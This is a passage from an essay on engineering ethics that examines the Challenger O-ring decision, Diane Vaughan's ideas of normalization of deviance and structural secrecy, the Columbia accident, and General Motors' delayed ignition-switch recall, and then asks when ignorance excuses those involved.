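The switch mattered because the evidence was inconclusive. The seals had held on 24 flights, sometimes with damage, and no shuttle had flown in weather nearly this cold. Nobody could prove that the joints would hold at 26 degrees, or that they would fail. On the same evidence, Challenger had to wait if Thiokol was required to show that the boosters were safe, but could launch if Thiokol was required to show that they were unsafe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he had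 been looking for proof of failure that he could not have found, since earlier seals had survived.

Some participants doubted that anything unusual had happened. Mulloy said he always tested the basis of a contractor's conclusions, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, said that it felt very much like an ordinary readiness review. Hardy said that nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two engineering students quote both men in a paper (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 2002). They reply that NASA could hardly have thought the boosters ready so far below 40 degrees unless it presumed, until someone showed otherwise, that a flight would succeed.

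NASA treated the two recommendations differently, which is the better evidence for a switch. Its officials questioned the advice to wait for most of two hours. Mulloy recalled that when Kilminster returned with the advice to launch, Reinartz asked for comments and there were none. An official who only wanted to test his contractor's reasoning would have wanted to know what had changed in half an hour.

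Something similar happened the next morning with another contractor and more senior NASA managers. Ice had formed on the launch tower, and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, did not know where the ice would go when the engines fired. One of its vice presidents told Aldrich's team that Rockwell could not assure them it was safe to fly. NASA's managers did not take this as a "no". The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but it criticized NASA for appearing once more to require proof that a launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, but the episode makes it harder to attribute the whole switch to Mulloy's manner on the telephone.

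### Which decisions belong to engineers

In his remark about hats, Mason assumed that managers were entitled to make this decision as managers. *Engineering Ethics* (2019), a textbook by Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard, Michael Rabins and others, gives criteria for judging whether managers are entitled to make a decision in that role.

A decision belongs to engineers if it requires their technical expertise, or if it falls under the ethical standards in engineering codes, especially the duty to protect public health and safety. A decision belongs to managers if it concerns the organization's well-being (for example, cost, scheduling, marketing or morale) *and* does not force engineers or other professionals to make unacceptable compromises with their own standards.

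These criteria reflect a difference in how the two groups tend to reason. Managers weigh all considerations against one another. Engineers set minimum standards of safety and quality first, and only then look at cost. In the textbook's example, an engineer is choosing a valve for a chemical plant. One model has contributed to fatal accidents and falls below the minimum specification, but a friend of her manager sells it. The other is excellent and costs 5 percent more, which the company can easily afford. This is plainly an engineer's decision. The textbook treats such cases as one end of a spectrum and does not try to define "unacceptable", on the grounds that no definition would settle the disputed cases in the middle.

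Mason gave two reasons for treating the launch as a management decision: the engineers were not unanimous, and nobody could calculate how long the inner ring would take to seal. The first is doubtful, since nobody in the room had argued for launching. In a talk the following year, Boisjoly recalled Mason asking the managers whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. The second is true, but it does not support Mason's conclusion, because deciding how cold rubber will behave without a calculation is still a technical judgment.

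The textbook concludes that Lund should have kept his engineering hat on. The temperature would be more than 20 degrees below that of any earlier launch, and engineers prefer to change conditions in small steps. Lives were at stake, and the astronauts had not agreed to this particular risk because they did not know about it. There was also no evidence that a delay would threaten Thiokol's survival. One could add that the managers' own reasons for launching were about erosion margins and the position of the outer ring, not cost or schedule, so they were making an engineering decision after they had stopped listening to the engineers.

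Michael Davis, who criticizes the "many hands" excuse, starts from the person rather than the decision. In *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (1992), Heinz Luegenbiehl and Davis ask what it would mean for Lund to think like a manager. One possible answer is that managers handle people and engineers handle things, so Lund's job was to handle his boss, his customer and his staff. They find this implausible because Mason was also an engineer and had just re-examined the technical evidence. They argue instead that thinking like an engineer also means following the profession's code of ethics. They describe such a code as a contract between professionals, who can serve a shared ideal (for engineers, safe and useful objects) better together than alone. Davis's essay *Thinking Like an Engineer* therefore treats the code as central to judging an individual engineer's conduct.

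On this view, Lund's promotion did not release him from the contract. According to the textbook, engineers who become managers also keep their obligation to the public. There is also a practical argument. Luegenbiehl and Davis attribute the Space Center's good safety record to its practice of not launching without the technical people's approval. If the vice president for engineering answers as a manager, nobody has given that approval, but everyone outside the room believes somebody has.

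### Where the distinction gives out

Managers have to weigh cost and schedule. According to an NPR report published by The Public's Radio for the fortieth anniversary, Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. However, nobody testified to thinking about the contract, and *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* reports that the sociologist Diane Vaughan found the popular story, that managers put schedule ahead of safety, to be mistaken.

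NASA's worry about its schedule was at least partly reasonable. A permanent 53-degree rule would have restricted winter launches for years, and McDonald recalled someone asking how NASA could then fly 24 missions a year from its planned site in California. But that night the group only had to decide whether to launch the next morning. Someone on the call mentioned that mornings in the fifties would return by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch, so a delay until then would have left time to debate the rule.

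The data were ambiguous, which is a more serious difficulty. On a test bench, Arnold Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then separated them slightly. At 100 degrees the ring kept contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees for more than ten minutes. These results suggested that a cold launch was dangerous, but full-size motors had also fired on test stands with their rings between 47 and 50 degrees, and the seals had held. McDonald objected that workers had repaired the putty inside those joints first, which they could not do before a flight. Other tests with cold gas, at 30 degrees, showed no effect of temperature.

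Thiokol's engineers had accepted risks before. Their own bench test suggested trouble with the seals at 75 degrees, an ordinary temperature in Florida, and they had kept supporting launches. One of the charts Boisjoly presented that night gave the reasons for continuing to fly with seals that sometimes leaked. He objected to launching outside the range of conditions in which they had flown before. That is a sensible rule under uncertainty, but 53 degrees was only the lowest temperature in their flight experience, and they had no evidence that the joint became dangerous at that point. Even McDonald said he could see why NASA challenged the 53-degree limit, but he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40.

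The principle that safety comes first was not enough to determine how cold was too cold, nor did it neatly divide engineers from managers. Hardy, a senior engineering official at Marshall, testified that none of the advisers he consulted during the break disagreed with his reading of the data. A rule that engineers should decide would therefore also have had to specify which engineers.

The distinction still has a more modest use despite these objections. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and then decide against it. But Mason persuaded Lund to change his answer rather than overruling him, so the people at Marshall and Kennedy heard a single company position. If Lund had repeated his advice and Mason had openly overruled him, Hardy would have had to decide whether to launch against the explicit advice of Thiokol's head of engineering. Less than an hour earlier,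 Hardy had said he would not go against the contractor. Requiring engineering and management to report separately might well have stopped the launch, even without settling who was right about the rubber.

### Tufte's chart and the engineers' reply

Edward Tufte, a writer on the visual display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers. In *Visual Explanations* he argued that they had the right theory but failed to show the evidence for it. They made 13 charts for the call, and none of them plotted O-ring damage against temperature. They also left out most of the undamaged flights. Tufte thought these were essential, because one cannot tell whether cold causes damage without knowing the temperatures at which no damage occurred.

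The engineers also concentrated on two flights with blow-by, one at 53 degrees and one at 75, which invited the reply that temperature made no difference. Tufte drew the graph he thought they should have made. It plots each flight's damage score against temperature, with the forecast for Challenger far to the cold side. He wrote that "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather" if NASA's managers had seen it.

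Robison and colleagues answered that Tufte had blamed the engineers without checking what they knew. The engineers had tried to get the temperatures for all the earlier flights but did not have them. Tufte assumed that they did and inferred that they were incompetent.

They also thought the graph was wrong. Its horizontal axis mixes air temperature with ring temperature, and the two can differ a good deal. On the January 1985 flight, the air was at 64 degrees at launch and the rings were at about 53. Its vertical axis combines several kinds of damage into one score. Tufte regarded erosion as the important kind, but the engineers were more worried about blow-by. An eroded ring may still seal the joint, but blow-by means that the ring has failed to seal in time, and in greater cold it might not seal at all. For the engineers, the evidence about temperature was the difference in soot between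 two flights. The soot from the 75-degree flight was light gray and covered a short arc, while the soot from the 53-degree flight was black and covered a much longer one.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but his reply is convincing about blame. Tufte judged the engineers as if they had information that others in the shuttle program had not given them. Tufte was still right that the undamaged flights were relevant, and a chart that included them would have been harder to dismiss than a comparison of two cases. It might still not have stopped the launch, because the coldest flight on it would have been at 53 degrees, and anyone who wanted proof of failure at 26 could have objected that the chart did not provide it.

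### What happened to the people on the call

The commission nearly missed the objections to the launch. At its first public hearing, Lovingood testified that there had been some concern about the cold and that Thiokol had recommended launching, but he did not mention the objections. Four days later, in a closed session, Mulloy said that everyone had concluded the temperatures were not a problem. According to The Public's Radio, McDonald, who was sitting at the back of the room, stood up and told the commissioners that Thiokol had advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees.

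Thiokol demoted McDonald. Members of Congress then vowed that the company would never get another NASA contract if it punished the engineers who had spoken out. Thiokol gave in and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, which he later called the best therapy in the world. He died in 2021. Boisjoly, who died in 2012, told the commission about his warnings and became a well-known speaker on engineering ethics. In 1987 he said that he had no regrets, because he had spoken to people with the power to stop the launch.

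The commission questioned the managers, and their names and answers appear throughout its report. But its formal findings about the decision refer to "Thiokol Management" and to management at Marshall without naming anyone. Mulloy and Lucas both retired from NASA in 1986.

Ebeling, who had called the first meeting that afternoon, felt guilty about the accident for thirty years. He told NPR's Howard Berkes in 2016 that God should have picked someone else for the job. After the interview, two people who had been on the call and had not heeded the engineers contacted Ebeling to tell him that he had done his job and had not made the decision. He died a few weeks later.

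At the fortieth anniversary of the launch, in January 2026, Russell said that NASA's officials had asked for something impossible, since to prove a launch unsafe "you have to show that it's going to fail". But he also regretted not telling the people on the other end, when the call resumed, that there was a dissenting view. Under Thiokol's division of labour, it was not his place to do so. Speaking up might have stopped the launch, though, because Lucas told the commission he would have objected if he had known how many of the engineers opposed it.

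NASA has since changed its procedures so that a contractor's objections reach the launch control team. Russell has been visiting its centres since April 2025 to talk to mission managers about listening to dissent under pressure.

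## How NASA's structure hid the O-ring record

By the night of the Challenger teleconference, O-ring damage had been turning up on shuttle flights for more than four years. Engineers first found it after the second flight, in November 1981. They studied it, explained it and recommended that flights continue, and they did the same many times afterwards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses two ideas to explain why the flights continued. In normalization of deviance, results that people first treated as warnings gradually come to seem normal. In structural secrecy, an organization's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing what others know, even though nobody intends to conceal it.

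### From no damage to acceptable damage

Field joints connected a booster's segments, and one of these joints failed on Challenger. Another type of joint connected the case to the nozzle. Both types had two O-rings. Workers packed putty in front of the rings to keep hot gas away, and Thiokol expected no gas to touch them.

Some engineers doubted the design before the shuttle flew. In a September 1977 test, they filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times ignition pressure. The metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together as intended. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, did. He wrote two memos, which his superior signed. In the first, he warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

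In November 1980 NASA classified the field joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, the outer ring. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the outer ring would seal once the pressure passed 40 percent of its expected maximum. After more tests, Marshall removed the R in December 1982, so the joint officially had no reliable backup. NASA's rules required one, so the joint could fly only with a formal exception, called a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Most of the managers involved still believed that the outer ring would work unless the parts fit unusually badly.

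| Flight | What engineers found | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion 0.053 inches deep in a field joint | Marshall told headquarters, but did not raise it at the next readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Headquarters accepted "some O-ring erosion", with a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas past the inner ring in two field joints, and the first heat damage to an outer ring | Headquarters accepted the risk |
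| April 1985 | A nozzle joint's inner ring eroded by 0.171 inches without ever sealing, and its outer ring by 0.032 | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", which Mulloy waived for each later flight |
| November 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints, with gas past one inner ring | Mulloy reported no anomalies to headquarters |

The limit of 0.090 inches came from Thiokol's analysis of how deeply a jet of gas could erode a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed, so the margin was about 5 percent. Later tests raised the tolerable depth to 0.125 inches. But the analysis assumed that the inner ring had sealed, and in April 1985 an inner ring failed to seal.

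Marshall and Thiokol blamed that failure on the leak check, in which workers pumped gas between the rings before a flight. They thought the pressure had been so low that the putty held the gas in and hid a faulty ring, so they raised the pressure on the nozzle joints, as they already had on the field joints. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could reach the rings through them. The share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12 percent at the lowest pressure to 88 percent at the highest. Field joints were damaged on one of the first nine flights and then, according to the commission's table, on six of the next fifteen (its text says more than half).

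The launch constraint applied only to the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put one on the field joint too. She suggested that if the analysis had been so wrong about one joint, it was suspect for the other. Mulloy answered that the outer ring had eroded only in the nozzle joint, and that the field joints already had the higher-pressure check. But the field joint had the weaker backup, so the same failure there would have been much more dangerous.

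### How each flight became a precedent

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes a sequence that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found damage and treated it as a sign of danger. They analysed it, identified a cause and calculated how much the joint could tolerate. They then reclassified the damage as an acceptable risk and recommended another flight. The shuttle's safe return supported the calculation, and similar damage no longer seemed to need a new argument. Mulloy later said that erosion was "no longer considered an anomaly" once NASA had accepted it and come to expect it.

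The warnings were also easy to misread as they arrived. Some were mixed, because several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one. Others seemed unlikely to recur, such as the damage in January 1985, which Thiokol attributed partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. As damage became frequent, people began to treat it as routine.

Richard Feynman compared these flights to Russian roulette, since NASA lowered its standards each time a shuttle returned safely. Vaughan disagrees, because engineers did a new analysis each time and did not believe they were gambling. I think she is right about what they believed, but Feynman is right about the evidence. Thiokol built a computer model to predict erosion, using data from flights and tests. None of those flights or tests had ended in disaster, so the model was unlikely to predict one.

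Vaughan argues that this pattern persisted because of what she calls the culture of production. Engineers and managers had both learned to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost money, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings".

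### How the structure kept the doubts from the top

Every launch needed approval at a series of readiness reviews. These began with the contractor and went up through Marshall and the program office at Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington. Vaughan argues that ordinary features of this system hid how serious the O-ring problem was, even from people who knew about the damage.

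Specialization made reviewers dependent on the people they were reviewing. Marshall's engineers knew liquid-fuelled rockets best, and its director, William Lucas, said they relied heavily on Thiokol's expertise in solid-fuelled ones. The Rogers Commission found that Johnson's many safety engineers lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

The doubts then dropped out as briefings were shortened for senior managers. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall still included a warning that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past the rings. The briefing that reached headquarters on 21 February was a single page and did not mention temperature. Vaughan found that day-long arguments at the lowest level were routinely reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top. This could happen without dishonesty, because a manager who thinks a problem is solved will naturally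 leave out the objections.

The volume of paperwork made it hard to tell which problems mattered. The shuttle had about 60,000 parts, and more than 700 of them had the same classification as the booster joints, so the classification did not set the joints apart. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in them.

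Senior officials therefore relied on signatures. Kilminster certified the boosters on 9 January 1986, and he and Mulloy both signed an endorsement on 15 January. The endorsement showed that they considered the boosters ready, but not what they had decided to accept. Weeks explained that he had signed the 1983 waiver because of a committee's review in 1980. That committee had worried about the joint and asked for full-scale tests, but it then relied on Marshall and Thiokol and accepted assurances that the existing tests were enough.

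A 1983 rule change made matters worse. Marshall had previously reported all problems with flight-critical hardware to the program office at Johnson, but now it had to report only those involving shared parts or connections between parts. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent its monthly problem reports to a long list of people, but the only one at Johnson was a flight control engineer. Many of the reports also still gave the field joint's old classification, 1R, including one from more than five weeks after the accident.

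Doubts also stayed inside Thiokol. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling began a report to Allan McDonald with the word "HELP!" because the team redesigning the seals kept running into delays. Ebeling told the team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had raised this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

On 19 August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol gave officials at NASA headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring damage and said that the lack of a good backup in the field joint was "most critical". They also said it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a new design. The commission thought the history alone was reason enough for NASA to fix the problem before the next flight. The briefing supports Vaughan's view that the structure hid the seriousness of the problem more than it hid the facts, because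 officials received the evidence along with an expert conclusion that the damage was tolerable.

### Misconduct, bad communication or sincere mistake

The commission blamed the launch partly on failures of communication and described an agency under relentless pressure to fly more often. Vaughan at first took its report to show that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, and she chose the case as an example of misconduct. About a year into her research, she checked three of the most controversial "violations" and found that NASA's rules had allowed all three.

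The waived launch constraints are Vaughan's best example. Commissioners took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document allowing an exception after that review. Feynman was also astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan found that the words also appeared on the charts for other parts of the shuttle, because engineers had to say before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

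NASA's own history of the Marshall center also disputes the commission's account. In its chapter *The Challenger Accident*, Dunar and Waring (1999) argue that Marshall's officials had studied the joints, sincerely thought them safe and told their superiors so. They attribute the silence in the reviews to confidence, not conspiracy. They give a lot of weight to the testimony of managers whom the commission had criticized, but they also fault Marshall and Thiokol for weak engineering, particularly for never comparing damage with temperature or leak-check pressure across all flights.

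That comparison was easy to make. All four flights with joints at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below had field joint damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer flights. The cold flights all came after the increase in leak-check pressure, which could also have explained the damage. But if the damage had been spread at random among the fifteen flights since that increase, it would have affected all four cold ones only about once in 90 times.

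Deciding between these accounts requires knowing what people believed before the accident. A private note showing that a manager certified the joint as safe while believing it was unsafe would be strong evidence of misconduct, but neither the commission nor Vaughan reports one. If managers had refused requests from engineers to ground the shuttle, that would support the account in which managers overrode engineers under pressure. But Mulloy said that nobody ever recommended suspending flights until the erosion was eliminated, and Vaughan found that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped write the earlier justifications for flying.

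According to Dunar and Waring, Marshall evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence from the conclusions of the August 1985 briefing. The sentence said that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. The deletion fits either account: it was an honest but serious error if Marshall's managers thought the sentence was false, and concealment if they thought it was true but inconvenient. Mulloy had openly disputed the effect of temperature since February, which is consistent with an honest error. A record from the time of why they wanted the sentence removed would be better evidence than their later testimony.

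Vaughan also overstates her case in places. She writes that nobody violated any rules, but the commission cites a requirement to report launch constraints to the program office at Johnson, and Marshall did not report this one. She accuses the commission of misrepresenting Ray's 1977 report, in which he called making "no change" to the design unacceptable, not the design itself. The commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes this correctly, though its introduction is less precise. Ray did call Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo. The evidence still favours the view that managers sincerely believed the risk was acceptable over the view that they knowingly gambled, but there was more dissent than Vaughan's account of a shared culture suggests.

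### "You make us sound like puppets"

Before publishing her book, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed at NASA and Thiokol. Only Roger Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." If history, budgets and culture explain every decision, it is hard to see what anyone could have done differently, or why Boisjoly's resistance mattered.

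Vaughan's answer is mainly about prevention. The same pressures would act on anyone in the same jobs, so dismissing a few managers would leave the cause of the accident in place. This is a good reason not to stop at dismissals, but it does not show that the managers were blameless, since they could still have been able to avoid a mistake that was easy to make.

Mulloy's response to the April 1985 flight is the clearest case. He knew that the inner ring had never sealed and had eroded more than twice as far as the latest prediction allowed. Those facts were enough to show him that the analysis was unreliable, without hindsight or a secret memo. In a 1988 interview, he said that if there had been a fatal error, it was accepting that damage and continuing to fly. We can accept Vaughan's explanation of how he came to do so and still hold him partly responsible, though less responsible than if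 he had known he was gambling.

### Who was responsible for the structure

Dennis Thompson's idea of design responsibility applies to different people. Martin Raines, the director of safety at Johnson, submitted the 1983 change that cut the reporting of problems, and an official signed it on behalf of Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program. Raines later said the change was meant to streamline the system for routine operations. The Rogers Commission found it hard to understand why a safety director would propose this, and harder to understand why the program office agreed.

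At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of the hardware, so he was not independent of the people he was supposed to check. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, had overall responsibility for safety. He told investigators that he would have insisted on a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the joint had lost its backup. But he had little means of finding out about safety problems, because only two of his staff of 20 worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

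Other decisions went back further. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 largely because it was cheap. Dunar and Waring quote Vaughan's finding that the company could earn up to 14 percent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for its safety record. To get extra money for the redesign, Thiokol would have had to request an engineering change and so admit that its design had failed. Vaughan also blames the White House and Congress, which cut the shuttle's budget at the start, and the NASA leaders who sped up the launch schedule to secure funding. Particular people made all these decisions, but those furthest from the joint could hardly have foreseen its failure, so they are easier to blame for creating a hazardous organization than for the deaths on Challenger.

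### Columbia

In her 1996 book Vaughan warned that budget pressure had returned to NASA and that few of the leaders who had lived through Challenger were still in charge. She predicted another accident. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

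The foam problem closely resembled the O-ring problem. Foam had come off on almost every flight, and Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* lists the finding that NASA did not fully understand why. The board described a "pattern of acceptance" in which the organization tolerated the foam loss without sufficient engineering justification, while the program's safety staff stayed silent. AP's *NASA culture at fault* reported the board's view that NASA's attitude to safety had improved little since 1986.

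This is a weaker test of Vaughan's theory than it looks. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she wrote most of the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents. She also didn't predict a date or cause, and almost any theory would have allowed for another shuttle failure eventually. Still, NASA's long acceptance of foam damage is evidence for her account, whoever wrote the chapter, because the hardware and most of the managers were different.

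NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that since Challenger even junior employees had been able to raise concerns that could halt a launch, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*. That reform would have helped Thiokol's engineers in 1986, who already thought the launch was dangerous. It does much less about a hazard that nearly everyone has come to regard as routine, because few people will object to it.

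Some of the reforms may have worked until money became short again, so the Columbia accident does not show that they were useless. The board described the safety program as eroded. But NASA also needed someone with the time, expertise and independence to check whether the reasons for accepting old problems were still good. A new channel for dissent could not do this, nor could new managers with the same budget and schedule.

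## The General Motors ignition switch

Engineers at General Motors (GM) discussed a faulty ignition switch in 2004 and 2005 and decided that it was not a safety problem. They did not realize that it could disable a car's airbags, whereas NASA's engineers knew that a failed O-ring could destroy a shuttle. GM recalled the cars in February 2014, twelve years after one of its engineers approved the switch.

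GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His Senate evidence, *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), reports that his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. But his law firm was GM's outside counsel, as Insurance Journal (2014) noted, and he later represented the company in its settlement with prosecutors. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes a statement of facts that GM accepted as true and that is harsher than Valukas's report on several points.

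### A switch that turned too easily

A small spring and plunger hold an ignition switch in the "Run" position until the driver turns the key. GM specified that turning the switch from Run to "Accessory" should take at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque. Samples from the supplier, Delphi, fell short. Some measured as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. In a finished car, a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key.

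When that happened on the road, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that triggers the airbags also shut down. The switch could therefore help cause a crash and then leave the people in the car without airbags.

Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the switch, knew about its low torque before production began. Delphi warned him in early 2002 that a fix might damage other parts of the switch, raise costs and cause delay. He told Delphi to carry on, and signed one email "tired of the switch from hell". GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion, which went on sale that year, and then in the Chevrolet Cobalt. According to Fortune (2014), Valukas found that DeGiorgio had told nobody that the switch was substandard. But prosecutors found an internal GM report from July 2001 that noted the weak plunger, so he was not the only person at GM with the information.

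### An inconvenience, not a danger

Customers complained almost at once. GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004 and closed it four months later without a fix, because none of the proposals was "an acceptable business case". One rejected idea, a redesigned key head, would have cost less than a dollar a car. The Cobalt's performance manager argued unsuccessfully that GM should fix the problem whatever the cost, because losing power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem.

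Cost mattered only because the engineers had failed to classify the problem as a safety issue. In a passage quoted in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), Valukas wrote that GM saw the stalls as "annoying but not particularly problematic", and that the problem then received less attention. In June 2005, two executives in charge of safety drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily turn the car off. GM still told a newspaper that this was not a safety issue.

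In February 2005, GM sent its dealers a notice that warned of a possible "stall" and suggested that customers take unnecessary items off their key rings (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). The senior manager of Product Investigations, the group that handled defects in cars already on the road, ordered the word "stall" left out of the formal bulletin that replaced the notice, to avoid attracting the attention of the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the plastic key insert that the bulletin recommended.

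### A new part with the old number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorized a stronger switch with a longer plunger. Against GM's normal practice, he kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. Investigators later found that airbags were failing in Cobalts up to the 2007 model year but apparently not in newer ones, and they could not explain why. When one of them asked DeGiorgio in early 2012 whether anything had changed, he said there had been no relevant changes.

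He denied it again in April 2013, when a lawyer suing GM over a fatal crash showed him X-rays of two switches with plungers of different lengths. The next day he took two switches apart himself and saw the difference. He later told Valukas that he should have changed the number.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, GM had a record of the change and other engineers knew about it. A March 2007 note in an inquiry into another problem with the Ion mentioned that DeGiorgio had increased the force of the plunger.

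### Who held which piece

| Who | What they knew | What they were missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeGiorgio | The first switch was below specification, and he had authorized a stronger one | Apparently, the connection with the airbags |
| Engineers on the inquiries of 2004 and 2005 | Drivers could knock the key out of Run and stall the car | That the airbags would fail too, and that the switch was below specification |
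| Certain other employees, by 2001 | Airbags do not work when the ignition is in Accessory or Off | That this switch would slip out of Run |
| Lawyers and the airbag engineer who worked with them, by early 2011 | Airbags had failed in Cobalts whose ignition was in Accessory or Off | Why the ignition was in that position |

Two outside investigators had already worked out most of this. In October 2006 two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin. The state trooper who examined the car reported that the ignition appeared to have been in Accessory, which prevented the airbags from deploying. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April 2007 and cited GM's bulletin about the switch. GM had the trooper's report in its files from 2007, according to MPR News. NHTSA also missed the connection. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures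 in GM Ignition Switch Recall* notes that the agency had commissioned a report that explained it.

Much of this looks like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Valukas also blamed GM's committees. He wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number" of them, but that he could not identify any actual decision-maker (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014).

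Valukas's witnesses had names for how people behaved in these meetings. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the transcript of a hearing in June 2014, records Representative Diana DeGette reading the definitions from his report. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards to indicate that someone else was responsible. In the "GM nod", which GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had described to Valukas, everyone in a meeting nodded in agreement with a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out. Some people were also afraid. One employee, Steven Oakley, told Valukas that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed GM had forced his predecessor out for doing so.

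Organizational structure explains less about what happened in Product Investigations. Its senior manager was one of the two executives who turned off a Cobalt with a knee in 2005. In May 2007, after questions from NHTSA, his group briefly looked into the airbag failures but did not follow up. Within two years, both the engine shutoff and the airbag failures had come before him, with no departmental boundary between them.

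### Twenty months of knowing

In July 2011 GM's lawyers took the unusual step of calling a meeting with Product Investigations, because they thought the airbag failures were getting too little attention. The investigator assigned afterwards made little progress. In March 2012, some engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault, and one of them noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt. They bought scales for weighing fish from a bait shop to measure the force needed to turn it. The next day an electrical engineer told his boss that the switch was probably causing the airbag failures. Better measurements in May confirmed that the force was below specification in most of the older cars.

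From then on, several people knew that the cars were dangerous, but they kept the matter out of GM's formal recall process for almost a year and a half. Some wanted an affordable repair, enough spare parts, and a full explanation of why newer cars were unaffected. In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag did not deploy. The recall committee voted on 31 January 2014.

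GM had to tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it existed. Only a committee of three vice presidents could make that determination, and no employee could report a defect until the committee had done so. GM's staff could therefore delay the determination, and with it the reporting deadline, by keeping the problem away from the committee.

### When ignorance excuses

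As Thompson applied the epistemic condition, ignorance excuses people who took reasonable care, but not those whose ignorance was negligent or deliberate. A negligent person may never have suspected anything, while a deliberately ignorant person suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. Courts call this wilful blindness and often treat it as knowledge.

When a person could not have known better at the time but is to blame for being in that position, philosophers trace the blame back to an earlier failure. Holly Smith gave the example of a doctor who harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. A recent medical journal had described the danger, but he had not bothered to read it. He does what he thinks best for the baby, so if we blame him, it is for not keeping up with his reading.

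Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen, at least roughly, what the earlier failure might lead to. Michael Zimmerman argues for a stricter limit. If the doctor sincerely saw nothing wrong in skipping the journal, that failure also came from ignorance, and we have to look further back for something he knew was wrong, which we often will not find. On this view, many people at GM would have an excuse, because engineers there seem to have believed that stalling was harmless. Most legal rules, and Thompson's standard for officials, depend only on what we could reasonably expect of the person. That seems the better test for people whose job is to look for danger.

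DeGiorgio, the engineer who approved the switch, knew about its low torque. He may not have known that this could affect the airbags, but that is a weak excuse, because a specification protects people against consequences that the engineer of a single part might not foresee. Approving the switch without telling anyone was negligent at best. Nothing suggests that he suspected the danger to the airbags and avoided checking. His denials in 2012 and 2013 are harder to judge. If he remembered the 2006 change, he knew the denials were false. If he had forgotten it, his ignorance was still his fault, because he had kept the old part number when it was easy to foresee that this would confuse people later.

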